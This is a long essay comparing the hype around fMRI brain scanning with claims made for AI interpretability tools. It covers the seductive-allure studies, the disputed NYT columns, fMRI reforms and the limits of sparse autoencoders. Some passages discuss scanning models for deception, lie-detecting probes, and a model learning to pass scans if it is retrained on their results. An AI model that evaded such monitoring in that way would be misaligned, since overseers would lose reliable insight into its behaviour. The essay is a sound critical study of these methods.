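Researchers disagree about why neuroscience language persuades people, and the answer affects whether to expect the same effect with AI. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think the effect is specific to neuroscience. In their second experiment, an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings 0.31 points more than an irrelevant sentence from social science, so the extra length can't be the whole explanation. In the third, they added sentences from genetics, biochemistry, physics and other natural sciences. The brain sentences raised ratings 0.33 points more than these did, even though the others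 also contained impressive technical terms. They suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation for anything the mind does. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were just as susceptible.

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor propose a more general cause: people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. They ranked six sciences from social science at the top, through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, to physics at the bottom. Half of their 259 participants read explanations that stayed at one level. The others read explanations with irrelevant information from the level below or, for physics, about smaller particles or more fundamental forces. For example, the lower-level explanation of why male lizards of one species bob their heads when they see another male added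 that aggression goes with raised testosterone. All versions were about the same length.

The lower-level explanations averaged 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.04 for the others. This preference could also explain why physics and genetics had a weaker effect in the other team's experiments, since those sciences are further from psychology in the hierarchy of sciences. But when Hopkins and colleagues analysed each science separately, the difference was clear only for psychology. It was borderline for the four sciences below psychology and reversed for social science, where people liked explanations less if they included psychology.

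Some later attempts to replicate the evidence for the general explanation have failed. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, FORRT's page tracking replications of the journal version of this work, lists one attempt, which failed. That attempt also failed to confirm that people prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may not have been a very sensitive test. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*. They ran three preregistered experiments with similar and in some cases identical materials, and could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time.

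I think the evidence currently favours the view that mentioning the brain makes explanations of the mind in particular more persuasive, rather than the view that people prefer lower-level explanations in general. On either view, the explanation doesn't need difficult vocabulary to persuade. Hopkins and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier work, technical terms such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain references to "brain scans".

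### How large the effect is, and who resists it

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with a total of 13,088 participants. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised people's ratings of it by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who read the neuroscience version would give a higher rating than someone who read the plain version about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the neuroscience made no difference.

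Results varied widely around this average. According to the analysis, a new experiment could find anything from a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.22) to a fairly large one (0.72). The true average may also be lower than the published one, because studies with positive results seemed more likely to be published. Text had a stronger effect than pictures, which supports the pattern in the individual experiments. The effect was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they decided a verdict or rated how convincing something was. In a summary for general readers, Bennett and McLaughlin add that the neuroscience does not objectively change understanding. People may therefore feel they understand more without being able to do anything new with the explanation.

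Expertise helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a classroom demonstration at the University of Göttingen, Väth and colleagues first had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. To the researchers' surprise, the good explanation scored 0.83 without a sentence about the brain and 0.28 with one. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way.

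They then tested all 18 findings online with 430 people, from school pupils to professors of neuroscience. The brain sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in the original study, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. For the curse of knowledge alone, people with roughly the students' level of education again preferred the good explanation without the brain sentence. The classroom result may therefore be due more to that example than to the students. Ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so it is risky to rely on a single vivid example.

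The participants weren't very good at spotting bad explanations in the first place. On the scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave high marks to sentences that only repeated the result.

### From brain talk to feature talk

Words about a mechanism thus persuade people more reliably than pictures of it do. This plausibly holds for explanations of AI too, but nobody seems to have tested it by adding irrelevant or false details about features or circuits to an account of a chatbot's behaviour. The closest evidence is a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools and that few could accurately describe the charts these tools produced. The tools explained the predictions of more conventional machine-learning models, but the study suggests that working with models professionally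 doesn't protect people in the way that expertise in neuroscience seemed to protect Weisberg's experts.

The two accounts of the brain effect make different predictions about AI interpretability. If people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts, they should be impressed by features and circuits, whatever researchers call them. If the effect depends on a belief that the brain explains the mind, it should carry over mainly to people who think of the network as the chatbot's brain. Phrases such as "MRI for AI" encourage people to think of the network this way, so the vocabulary might make weak explanations more convincing.

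An experiment could test this directly. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer. A good explanation might be that its training rewarded answers people liked, and people like agreement, while a circular one would be that the model tends to go along with its users. Researchers could add an irrelevant sentence to either explanation, saying that features in the middle layers respond to opinions. Some participants would read about "features" found by "analysis", others about "neurons" found by a "brain scan", and a control group would read an equally long sentence about the company's data centre. To test the effect of false detail, the researchers could use a feature description from a network with random weights. They should also ask participants to predict what the chatbot will do in new situations, since people may find an explanation satisfying without learning anything from it.

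The psychologists in these experiments made sure that their brain sentences were irrelevant, but in interpretability, information about a network's internals is often relevant. The Dallas explanation predicts that replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California will change the answer to Sacramento, and that is what happened. Someone told only that the model can name state capitals could not have predicted this.

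The sentence "the model lied because its deception feature was active" may be much closer to the circular explanations. If researchers named the feature after reading passages about lying, and never tested what changing it does, the sentence adds little to the observation that the model lied. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists a related bias, a preference for explanations that add an empty label, and an untested feature name can easily become such a label.

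The written summary in an interpretability report may therefore persuade readers more than the attribution graph does, so the usual advice to be wary of vivid pictures may direct attention to the wrong part. This applies even more to methods such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn network activations into ordinary sentences. Readers can test an explanation by deleting every mention of the model's internals and checking whether the same predictions still follow. If they do, the internal details haven't added anything readers can test.

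## How neuroscientists answered the hype, and what interpretability researchers have done

Few newspaper readers can check a claim about brain scans, so they depend on specialists to object when one is wrong. Neuroscientists objected in the New York Times in 2007 and 2011. They also changed how they ran and reported their studies, but that took much longer. Interpretability researchers have been quick to publish criticism of their own methods, but many of them work for the companies whose claims need checking.

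### Twenty voters in a scanner

The claim that John Edwards disgusted some voters came from *This Is Your Brain on Politics* (Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), a column in the New York Times of 11 November. It described scans of 20 swing voters, ten men and ten women. Each spent nearly an hour looking at photographs of the leading presidential candidates, then clips from their speeches, then the photographs again. The voters also rated the candidates on a questionnaire before and after.

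Most of the findings paired a brain region with a feeling. Photographs of Mitt Romney activated the amygdala, which the team took as a sign of anxiety. People who disliked Hillary Clinton showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, as if they were "battling unacknowledged impulses to like" her. Where the scans and the questionnaires differed, the team tended to give more weight to the scans. Voters seemed to feel empathy for Fred Thompson in the scanner but didn't report it in their answers, and the team thought he might gain an advantage as people saw more of him. Voters gave Barack Obama fairly high ratings, but on first viewing his photographs produced less brain activity than anyone else's, so the team concluded that he had yet to make an impression on some of them.

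Three of the seven authors worked for FKF Applied Research, a company that sold marketing studies based on fMRI.

Farah's guest post from the same morning, *This is Your Brain on Politics*, singled out the inferences about Romney and Edwards. Three days later the Times printed a letter, *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), from 17 cognitive neuroscientists at 14 universities in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They included Chris Frith of University College London, Elizabeth Phelps of New York University and Tor Wager of Columbia. Russell Poldrack, who worked at the same university as Iacoboni, wrote the draft. He had published his analysis of reverse inference the year before.

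They objected that most brain regions take part in many mental states. The amygdala, for example, also responds to arousal and positive emotions. They added that the study had apparently not gone through peer review and that the column gave too little detail to evaluate its conclusions. But they said they were very excited about the possibility of using scans to study political decisions.

Poldrack was blunter with a reporter, calling the column "closer to astrology than it was to real science" (Miller, 2008, *Growing Pains for fMRI*). Miller points out that the two candidates who had left voters "unengaged", Obama and John McCain, were by then running against each other for president. Their success is weak evidence against the column, since the team had scanned only 20 swing voters, the summer before.

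### Iacoboni's defence

In *Brain and politics 2.0*, Iacoboni (2008) accused his critics of hypocrisy, with some justification. One signatory, John Cacioppo, had interpreted activity in the striatum as a response to reward, though his experiment could not show this. Aron and Poldrack had read activity in a frontal area as a sign that the brain was dealing with conflict. Poldrack admitted to Miller that critics of the column used reverse inference too, and called it a problem the field needed to confront.

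Iacoboni's defence of the column itself was weaker. He had counted more than 1,000 papers that linked the amygdala with anxiety and fewer than 100 that linked it with happiness, so he thought anxiety was the more likely explanation. But these totals depend on what researchers choose to study. Suppose they had run 2,000 experiments on anxiety and 200 on happiness, and the amygdala had been active in half of each. The totals would be 1,000 and 100, but the amygdala would respond equally often to both emotions, so its activity would be no reason to prefer anxiety. Iacoboni also needed to know how many experiments on each emotion had found no amygdala activity.

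He also thought the letter contradicted itself, because it said there was too little detail to evaluate the conclusions and then called them unfounded. But the two criticisms are consistent, since "the amygdala was active, so the voters were anxious" is a bad argument whatever the scans showed.

Poldrack suggested a better study to Miller. Researchers could record the pattern of brain activity when people look at things known to make them anxious, such as spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles, and then check whether Romney's photograph produces a matching pattern. This would still be a reverse inference, but some evidence would support it.

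### Love and the ringing iPhone

Four years later the Times printed a similar claim. In *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, Lindstrom (2011), a branding consultant, described an experiment he had run with MindSign Neuromarketing. Eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 heard or watched an iPhone ring and vibrate. Lindstrom reported a "flurry of activation" in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion, and concluded that people were not addicted to their iPhones but loved them. He mentions no scans of the same people with a partner or relative, or with another brand of phone. Without those comparisons, readers couldn't tell whether the response had anything to do with love or with iPhones.

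Poldrack wrote a blog post titled "NYT Op-Ed + fMRI = complete crap" and organised another letter. Forty-five neuroscientists from seven countries signed it, according to Research Live's *Lindstrom brain science claims ‘unsupported’*. Five of them, including Poldrack, Phelps and Aron, had also signed the 2007 letter.

The full text, which Poldrack (2011), in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, put on his website, points out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies. That figure limits how much an active insula can tell anyone. By Bayes' theorem,

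P(love | insula active) = P(insula active | love) × P(love) / P(insula active)

The first term on the right can't exceed 1, the value it would have if love always activated the insula. So if the last term is one third, seeing the insula active can at most triple the probability of love. Someone who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that people love their phones should end up no higher than 15 per cent. The letter adds that studies of decision-making link the insula more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

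The Times printed the letter within about four days of the column but did not allow a long list of names. Poldrack (2011) explained this in *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times*, where he published the list himself. Yarkoni, who had signed, complained that the editors cut the text until "it almost disappeared". In the uncut version, the signatories reminded the newspaper that some of them had made the same point in 2007. That first letter was quick and correct, but it evidently did not stop the Times from printing another unreviewed study with the same flaw.

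### Neuro-realism, and a book that went down too well

Éric Racine, a bioethicist in Montreal, and two colleagues had already named three trends in this kind of newspaper coverage in *fMRI in the public eye* (2005). *Neuro-realism* is treating an experience as more real because a scan shows it, *neuro-essentialism* is treating the brain as if it were the person, and *neuro-policy* is using scans to support a political or social cause. Bownds (2007), in *selling brain science neurorealism*, repeats one of their examples, a Boston Globe article about fatty foods activating reward centres in the brain.

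Not all of the coverage was gullible. *Brain Imaging* (Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, 2006), a study of ten years of press reports on fMRI, found that journalists discussed scientific validity and interpretation more than ethics. But *Responsible Reporting*, a later study of neuroimaging in newspapers, found sensational topics and wording more often in the group of articles that discussed limitations or criticised the research. Fortune's and Time's reports on the Dallas research likewise combined a vivid comparison with a fair account of its limits.

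The best-known popular attack on brain hype was *Brainwashed* (2013), by the psychiatrist Sally Satel and the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld. One of their examples, retold in Scientific American's *MIND Reviews*, is a study commissioned by the snack company Frito-Lay, in which women who looked at a shiny bag of crisps showed increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Frito-Lay interpreted this as guilt and switched to matte bags. In the 2007 Times column, activity in the same region was interpreted as a sign of mixed feelings about Hillary Clinton.

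Satel and Lilienfeld blamed credulous journalists, entrepreneurs and what they called "an occasional overzealous neuroscientist". They accepted that fMRI was useful in medicine and that neuroscience could help explain every kind of experience. Some readers missed these qualifications. *Brainwashed*, a short review in Science News, summarises their book as an argument that neuroscientists had turned "brain scans into brain scams". Times columnist David Brooks concluded that the brain is not the mind, and that it is probably impossible to understand someone's emotions from a map of brain activity.

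In *The Problem with the Neuroscience Backlash*, Marcus (2013) praised the book but thought it was prone to such misreadings because it dwelt on what neuroscience could not yet do. Brooks had argued that an emotion spread across the whole brain can't be read from a scan. Marcus called this simply false, citing a study in which Jack Gallant's team used whole-brain patterns to work out, with surprising accuracy, which part of a film people were watching. Phelps, who had signed both letters against hype, told Marcus that the logical conclusion of the backlash would be to rule out brain science in treating mental disorders, which she called ridiculous.

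Marcus had the stronger argument, though one of his examples looks weaker now. He mentioned early signs that scans could distinguish depressed people from healthy ones, but nine years later no such test was in clinical use.

In *The End of Neuro-Nonsense*, Engber (2013) asked whether the period of mindless brain research was already over when the book came out. It was nearly over, at least as far as the statistics were concerned.

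### What changed inside the field

The standard account of the reforms is *Scanning the horizon* (Poldrack, Baker and colleagues, 2017). Its authors include Edward Vul, who had exposed the puzzlingly high correlations, and Thomas Nichols, who had helped to expose the cluster problem, so by this point some of the field's sharpest critics were writing its advice. They recommended that researchers:

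- calculate in advance how many volunteers they need;
- preregister the analysis, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results;
- label anything they did not plan as exploratory, and check it on new data;
- share their code and the complete statistical map, including voxels below the threshold.

They did not want to prescribe a single correct analysis, because different studies may need different ones and many of the best findings had come from new methods.

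For reporting, they pointed to a standard from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, the field's professional society. INCF, a body that promotes standards in neuroscience, describes the standard as a set of checklists with more than 100 items in seven areas, from experimental design to data sharing.

The easiest reform to measure is correction for multiple comparisons. In studies from 2007 to 2012, 41 per cent reported no correction. When Poldrack and colleagues checked 65 recent papers in May 2016, three gave only uncorrected results and four gave a mixture of corrected and uncorrected ones. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 95.6 per cent of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected statistics. The surveys chose their papers differently, but those differences probably don't account for so large a change, which suggests that most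 researchers had accepted the dead salmon study's case for correction.

However, the corrections were not necessarily good ones. In 22 of the 65 papers, Poldrack and colleagues couldn't work out which method the researchers had used. In nine papers, the researchers had analysed the scans with one software package but taken the correction from elsewhere, usually from a rival package. The first package had good corrections of its own, so this added work for no obvious benefit, and Poldrack's team suspected that some researchers had looked for a method that let more results through. None of the 65 papers used permutation tests, which generally control false positives more accurately.

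Sample sizes grew more slowly than the field needed. In 2015, the median single-group study had 28.5 participants. The team calculated that half of all studies that year had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was larger than about 0.75 standard deviations. In high-quality scans of people doing a gambling task, only a tenth of the voxels in the relevant regions showed effects larger than 0.5 standard deviations.

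Preregistration has spread, but researchers have shown little enthusiasm for it. *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging*, a survey published in 2018, found that few MRI researchers had preregistered a study or published their data or code, though many planned to.

 

Preregistration was more common by 2022. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a survey of 283 fMRI researchers in which 57.6 per cent had preregistered at least one study, though only 55 per cent of those said they were willing to preregister their next one. People who answer surveys about preregistration are probably keener on it than their colleagues. However, *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* counted public registrations instead and also found an upward trend, as the researchers in the 2018 survey had predicted of themselves.

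### The picture that outlived its caption

Criticism of the hype can also go too far, as when people cite the salmon study against fMRI in general. In *Go Figure*, Paul Taylor and 41 colleagues blame this misreading on the study's only figure, which shows the coloured voxels found before correcting for multiple comparisons. Only the text reports that no active voxels remained after the correction.

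The original data were no longer available, so Taylor's team scanned another dead salmon, using a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus. Clusters again appeared in the uncorrected image but not in the corrected one, and the team printed the two side by side. They also made a version in which results below the threshold fade gradually instead of disappearing. It showed blotches all over the image, unrelated to the fish's anatomy. A reader who saw it would suspect noise even if a cluster had survived the correction.

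They likewise complain that other researchers overwhelmingly cite the 70-team study as proof that fMRI results depend on who analyses them, and seldom mention that most of the underlying maps were alike. Using data from that study, Taylor's team also showed how unstable results can be under a strict threshold. Removing one person from a group of about 47 cut the number of clusters by a quarter in one case and raised it by 18 per cent in another, while the faded maps hardly changed.

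Taylor and colleagues are promoting their own way of drawing brain maps, and they did not test whether the salmon figure caused the misreading. In the psychologists' experiments, pictures had little effect on how people judged an explanation they had just read. But pictures may have more effect on what people remember years later, and in the salmon case the text and the picture suggested different conclusions.

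Demonstrations in interpretability research could easily be misread the way the dead salmon study was. Readers who remember only the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* may conclude that the whole field studies noise, although the paper calls for better comparisons. Critics who publish an impressive explanation of a random network should therefore publish the result of the proper test next to it.

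### Interpretability's critics

Interpretability researchers have reported problems with their own methods. In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), until then its leading approach. According to AI Frontiers, the team had found its results disappointing, and SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

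That test was hard for SAEs to win, because researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a detector for it. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The later auditing games tested this ability, and SAEs again made little difference overall. DeepMind's decision looks sound in hindsight, and it came nine months before Nanda's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether.

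In their May 2025 AI Frontiers critique, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point to the field's record and also argue that any short explanation of a modern model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

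Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Its researchers spent months identifying components that seemed to carry out one particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend moving resources to *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model, without tracing individual circuits.

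The argument about size is strong against the hope that a scan could "fully reveal" a model, but much weaker against diagnosis, because a doctor can recognise measles without a complete account of the patient. Researchers who use representation engineering also have to show that a pattern is labelled correctly and that steering doesn't simply disrupt the model. In the AuditBench experiments, the auditing agent performed worse when models were steered towards honesty than when it used plain chat.

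Machine-learning researchers themselves found the failures on that list. They exposed the problems with saliency maps and with the BERT neuron, and DeepMind's researchers reported the limits of both the Chinchilla study and their own SAEs. These findings are evidence that the field checks its work, though a sceptic can also count them as failures of interpretability.

Papers from the AI laboratories are often frank about their limitations too. Anthropic's researchers, for example, admitted that the circuits they published were success cases. The 2007 column contains no similar admission, and it never mentions that the amygdala responds to anything besides anxiety.

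Neuroscientists have both praised and criticized interpretability research. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed Anthropic's workspace experiments as a landmark. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, is more pessimistic about the search for circuits. It cites proofs that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With 20 neurons, each either silenced or left alone, there are already 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case. But the essay also describes interventions that tie a behaviour to the wrong part of a network, and it argues that neuroscientists use the same reasoning on brains with far fewer ways to catch the mistake.

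### Who is in a position to object

These criticisms of interpretability each came from one person or team, as did Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the hype over single neurons and the LessWrong critique of Anthropic's system card. None resembled the letters of 2007 and 2011, in which people from many institutions answered a specific claim within days, in the newspaper that had printed it.

Amodei's essay would be a poor target for such a letter, because it already contains most of the qualifications that critics would ask for. Better targets would be the retellings that leave out those qualifications, or a headline such as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

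Separate teams have proposed sensible reforms, such as null models and consistency scores for features, but these are similarly scattered across papers. Imaging researchers, by contrast, could use a single checklist backed by a professional society.

The biggest difference between the two fields is who employs the experts. Every signatory of the 2007 letter gave a university address, while the column they criticised had three authors from a company that sold brain scans to marketers. In interpretability, many of the leading experts work for the companies that make both the models and the claims. They can publish negative results about a method, as DeepMind's team did, but it would be harder for them to contradict their own chief executive in a newspaper. If they criticised a competitor, readers might question their motives.

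Anthropic's invited commentaries on the workspace research are a partial answer. They included criticism from Nanda, who works for a competitor. But Anthropic chose the commentators and published their remarks itself, so the commentaries are less independent than an unsolicited letter.

University researchers are freer to speak, but they can't inspect Claude's weights. This matters a great deal for some claims, such as how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, and very little for others. The neuroscientists who wrote to the Times in 2007 hadn't seen the voters' scans either, and they didn't need to, because they mainly objected to inferring a feeling from an active brain region. Anyone can make the same objection to the claim that a model lied because its "deception" feature was active, without having access to the model.

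## Where the scanning comparison misleads in both directions

Anthropic's researchers can read and change every number in Claude, although outsiders can't inspect its weights. Neuroscientists have never had such access to a human brain, so comparing interpretability to brain scanning makes interpretability sound weaker than it is. The comparison also makes it sound stronger than it is, because people trust hospital MRI for reasons that don't apply to AI.

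### What researchers can do with a network

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. An fMRI scan divides the brain into some 150,000 voxels and returns one number for each, so each number covers roughly 570,000 neurons. The signal also takes four to six seconds to peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in all its MLPs combined, few enough to fit in a single fMRI voxel. But a researcher can record each of them separately at every token, which gives 459 million values for a 1,000-token text. The comparison is only rough, because an artificial neuron is much simpler than a real one.

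| | fMRI of a person | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit recorded | A voxel, with hundreds of thousands of neurons or more | One neuron |
| Timing | A blood response that lasts 12 to 20 seconds | A separate value for every token |
| Repeating the measurement | The signal varies from scan to scan | The same numbers, apart from rounding |
| Changing one part | Rarely possible, and never precisely | Possible for any activation or connection |
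| Comparison system without the mechanism | Hard to find | A copy with random weights |
| Cases with a known answer | Researchers can set the task but not the mechanism | Researchers can train a fault into a copy |

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that researchers have more access to artificial neural networks than they have even to *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. She adds that this access removes some convenient excuses for puzzling results. A neuroscientist can blame an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but someone who studies an artificial network has recorded everything.

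This access let Mariya Toneva's team run an experiment that nobody could have run on a volunteer's brain. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains that words with more letters usually have more sounds when spoken, so a model that represents word length can predict activity in a region that responds to sounds. When her team located and disrupted the information about word length inside the model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

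The word "scan" also leaves out that researchers can change a model's behavior, which an MRI scanner can't do to a patient. Amodei stretches the metaphor to cover this when he says the "MRI of interpretability" can help with interventions "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain". His example is Golden Gate Claude, a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified the feature for it.

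### An instrument that researchers have to train

Physicists had studied how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields for decades before anyone built a medical MRI scanner. That physics is the same in every patient, and engineers can check a scanner by scanning a *phantom*, an object whose contents they know.

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each new model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that an SAE loses some of the model's original activity because training pushes it to use few features. Transcoders are approximations too, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which describes Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders.

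To find out how much the lost activity matters, researchers can put the SAE's output back into the model in place of the original activations and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The usual measure is

cross-entropy = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A higher number means worse predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the increase for nine models, five of which appear here. The last column shows the increase as the average fall (a geometric mean) in the probability of the actual next token.

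| Model | Cross-entropy of the original | Increase with SAE output | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 8% |

Some of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers let one dominant direction in the activations bypass the SAE, the increase shrank by 44 per cent for Qwen, but by 11 per cent or less for the other eight models. The damage can be much greater when researchers replace more of the model. When Anthropic's features replaced every MLP in the small test model, the next token matched the original model's only about half the time. The largest of the nine models has about 9 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the much larger models that companies would most want to scan.

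Many papers report a more flattering number, the share of the loss "recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

recovered = (CE with zeros − CE with SAE output) / (CE with zeros − CE of the original)

CE is cross-entropy, and "with zeros" means the researchers replaced the activations with zeros. A score of 1 means the SAE output works as well as the original, and 0 means it is no better than zeros. But zeros can damage a model so badly that almost any SAE output would score well. Suppose zeros reduced Pythia-6.9B to guessing at random from 50,000 tokens, a cross-entropy of about 10.8. Its SAE would then score 0.97, even though the probability of the actual next token falls by 21 per cent.

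Averages can also hide rare failures. An average increase in loss of 0.08 could come from a slight increase on every token, or from no increase on 99 per cent of tokens and an increase of 8 on the other 1 per cent, which would divide the probability of those tokens by about 3,000. If the model deceived someone only in that 1 per cent, the SAE might miss it and still score well.

### No healthy population and no list of diseases

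A radiologist can recognise an abnormal liver because doctors have recorded what normal livers look like and pathologists have spent more than a century linking abnormal tissue to disease. If a "deception" feature is active in 2 per cent of a model's answers, nobody can look up whether that is high. A developer can compare the model with its previous version, but this may not reveal a fault that both share. Studying models with deliberately planted faults helps, although faults that arise on their own may look different.

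There is also no agreed list of disorders. Amodei's proposed checkup would look for deception and power-seeking, but also for the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", which aren't all faults. Even deception isn't always a fault. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes three hypothetical circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another keeps the home addresses of public figures private, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A scan might flag all three as deceptive, but a developer should remove only the one that misleads regulators. To decide that, the developer needs a view about who is entitled to which information, which the scan can't provide.

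An AI model can also change in response to the scan, since retraining it on the results may teach it to pass. Amodei therefore wants to keep scans separate from training.

### Whether there is a mind to scan

Google DeepMind (2025) described its new tools as a microscope that lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". People who doubt that models think would reject that description, however well the tools worked.

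This matters for lie detection. On the standard definitions that Williams and colleagues discuss, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. Both require mental states, and Williams and colleagues call it "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. One could instead define deception by its effects, as persistently misleading users in predictable ways. But then the evidence that a model deceives would be its answers and their effects on users, and a scan of its internal state could at most help predict them.

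The other option is to look for states that work enough like beliefs. An early study of this kind was "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes used in such studies generalised poorly, and argued that a signal counts as a belief only if the model uses it to guide suitable behaviour. Other researchers then built better test sets and added interventions. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees. This approach is sensible because a developer can measure how belief-like a state is without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

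### Neuroscience on a chip that plays Donkey Kong

Full access to a network doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it. Batson said they can do all the experiments they want on one, in reply to people who doubt that anyone will understand one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Others had dissolved its casing, photographed the circuits and built a simulation of all 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to circuits that add or compare them, and stores the result.

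Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They first imitated a study of brain damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
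| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Each of the 186 transistors is part of a simple general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two numbers. A game fails without that transistor if its opening happens to depend on the circuit, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of the transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

They also drew *tuning curves*, which neuroscientists use to show how a neuron's firing rate varies with, for example, the brightness of an image. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. The pattern probably reflects different stages of the game.

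Another of their methods resembles an SAE. They used it to describe the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns, and chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but someone who knew only them would still not know how the chip adds two numbers.

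The researchers had a complete recording, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. In Lindsay's words, "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

### Better questions and better tools

Jonas told Science News that when he presented the work at a workshop, some people loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip runs whatever program someone loads, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Brains also have circuits that can take over when others fail.

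A neural network is closer to the brain on both points. Its weights contain what it has learned, and the rest of the network can compensate when a researcher deletes a component. A network trained on Donkey Kong could therefore have a part that serves only that game. The chip study shows that deletion experiments can't by themselves distinguish a specialised part from a general one that the task happens to need, but it doesn't show that these experiments fail on networks.

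Jonas and Kording thought neuroscientists could understand the chip, but not with the approaches they were using. They suggested controlling exactly which instructions the chip runs, so that an experiment isolates one operation. They also wanted methods for finding small parts inside larger ones, and better theories, since someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes how a researcher might reverse engineer a computer chip. The researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates, then with larger circuits such as adders, and eventually with the whole chip. This would probably work because engineers designed the chip in modules. Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar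 structure. The same doubt applies to language models, where SAE features are one guess at what the modules might be.

The approach has worked on small systems. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, which has fewer than a hundred neurons. The analysis uses engineering methods to work out the circuit's effective structure and find connection strengths that reproduce its dynamics.

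The best example in an artificial network is probably the curve detector that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. The team generated the images that most excited each neuron in the early layers and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect.
2. They checked the neurons that seemed to detect curves on ordinary photographs.
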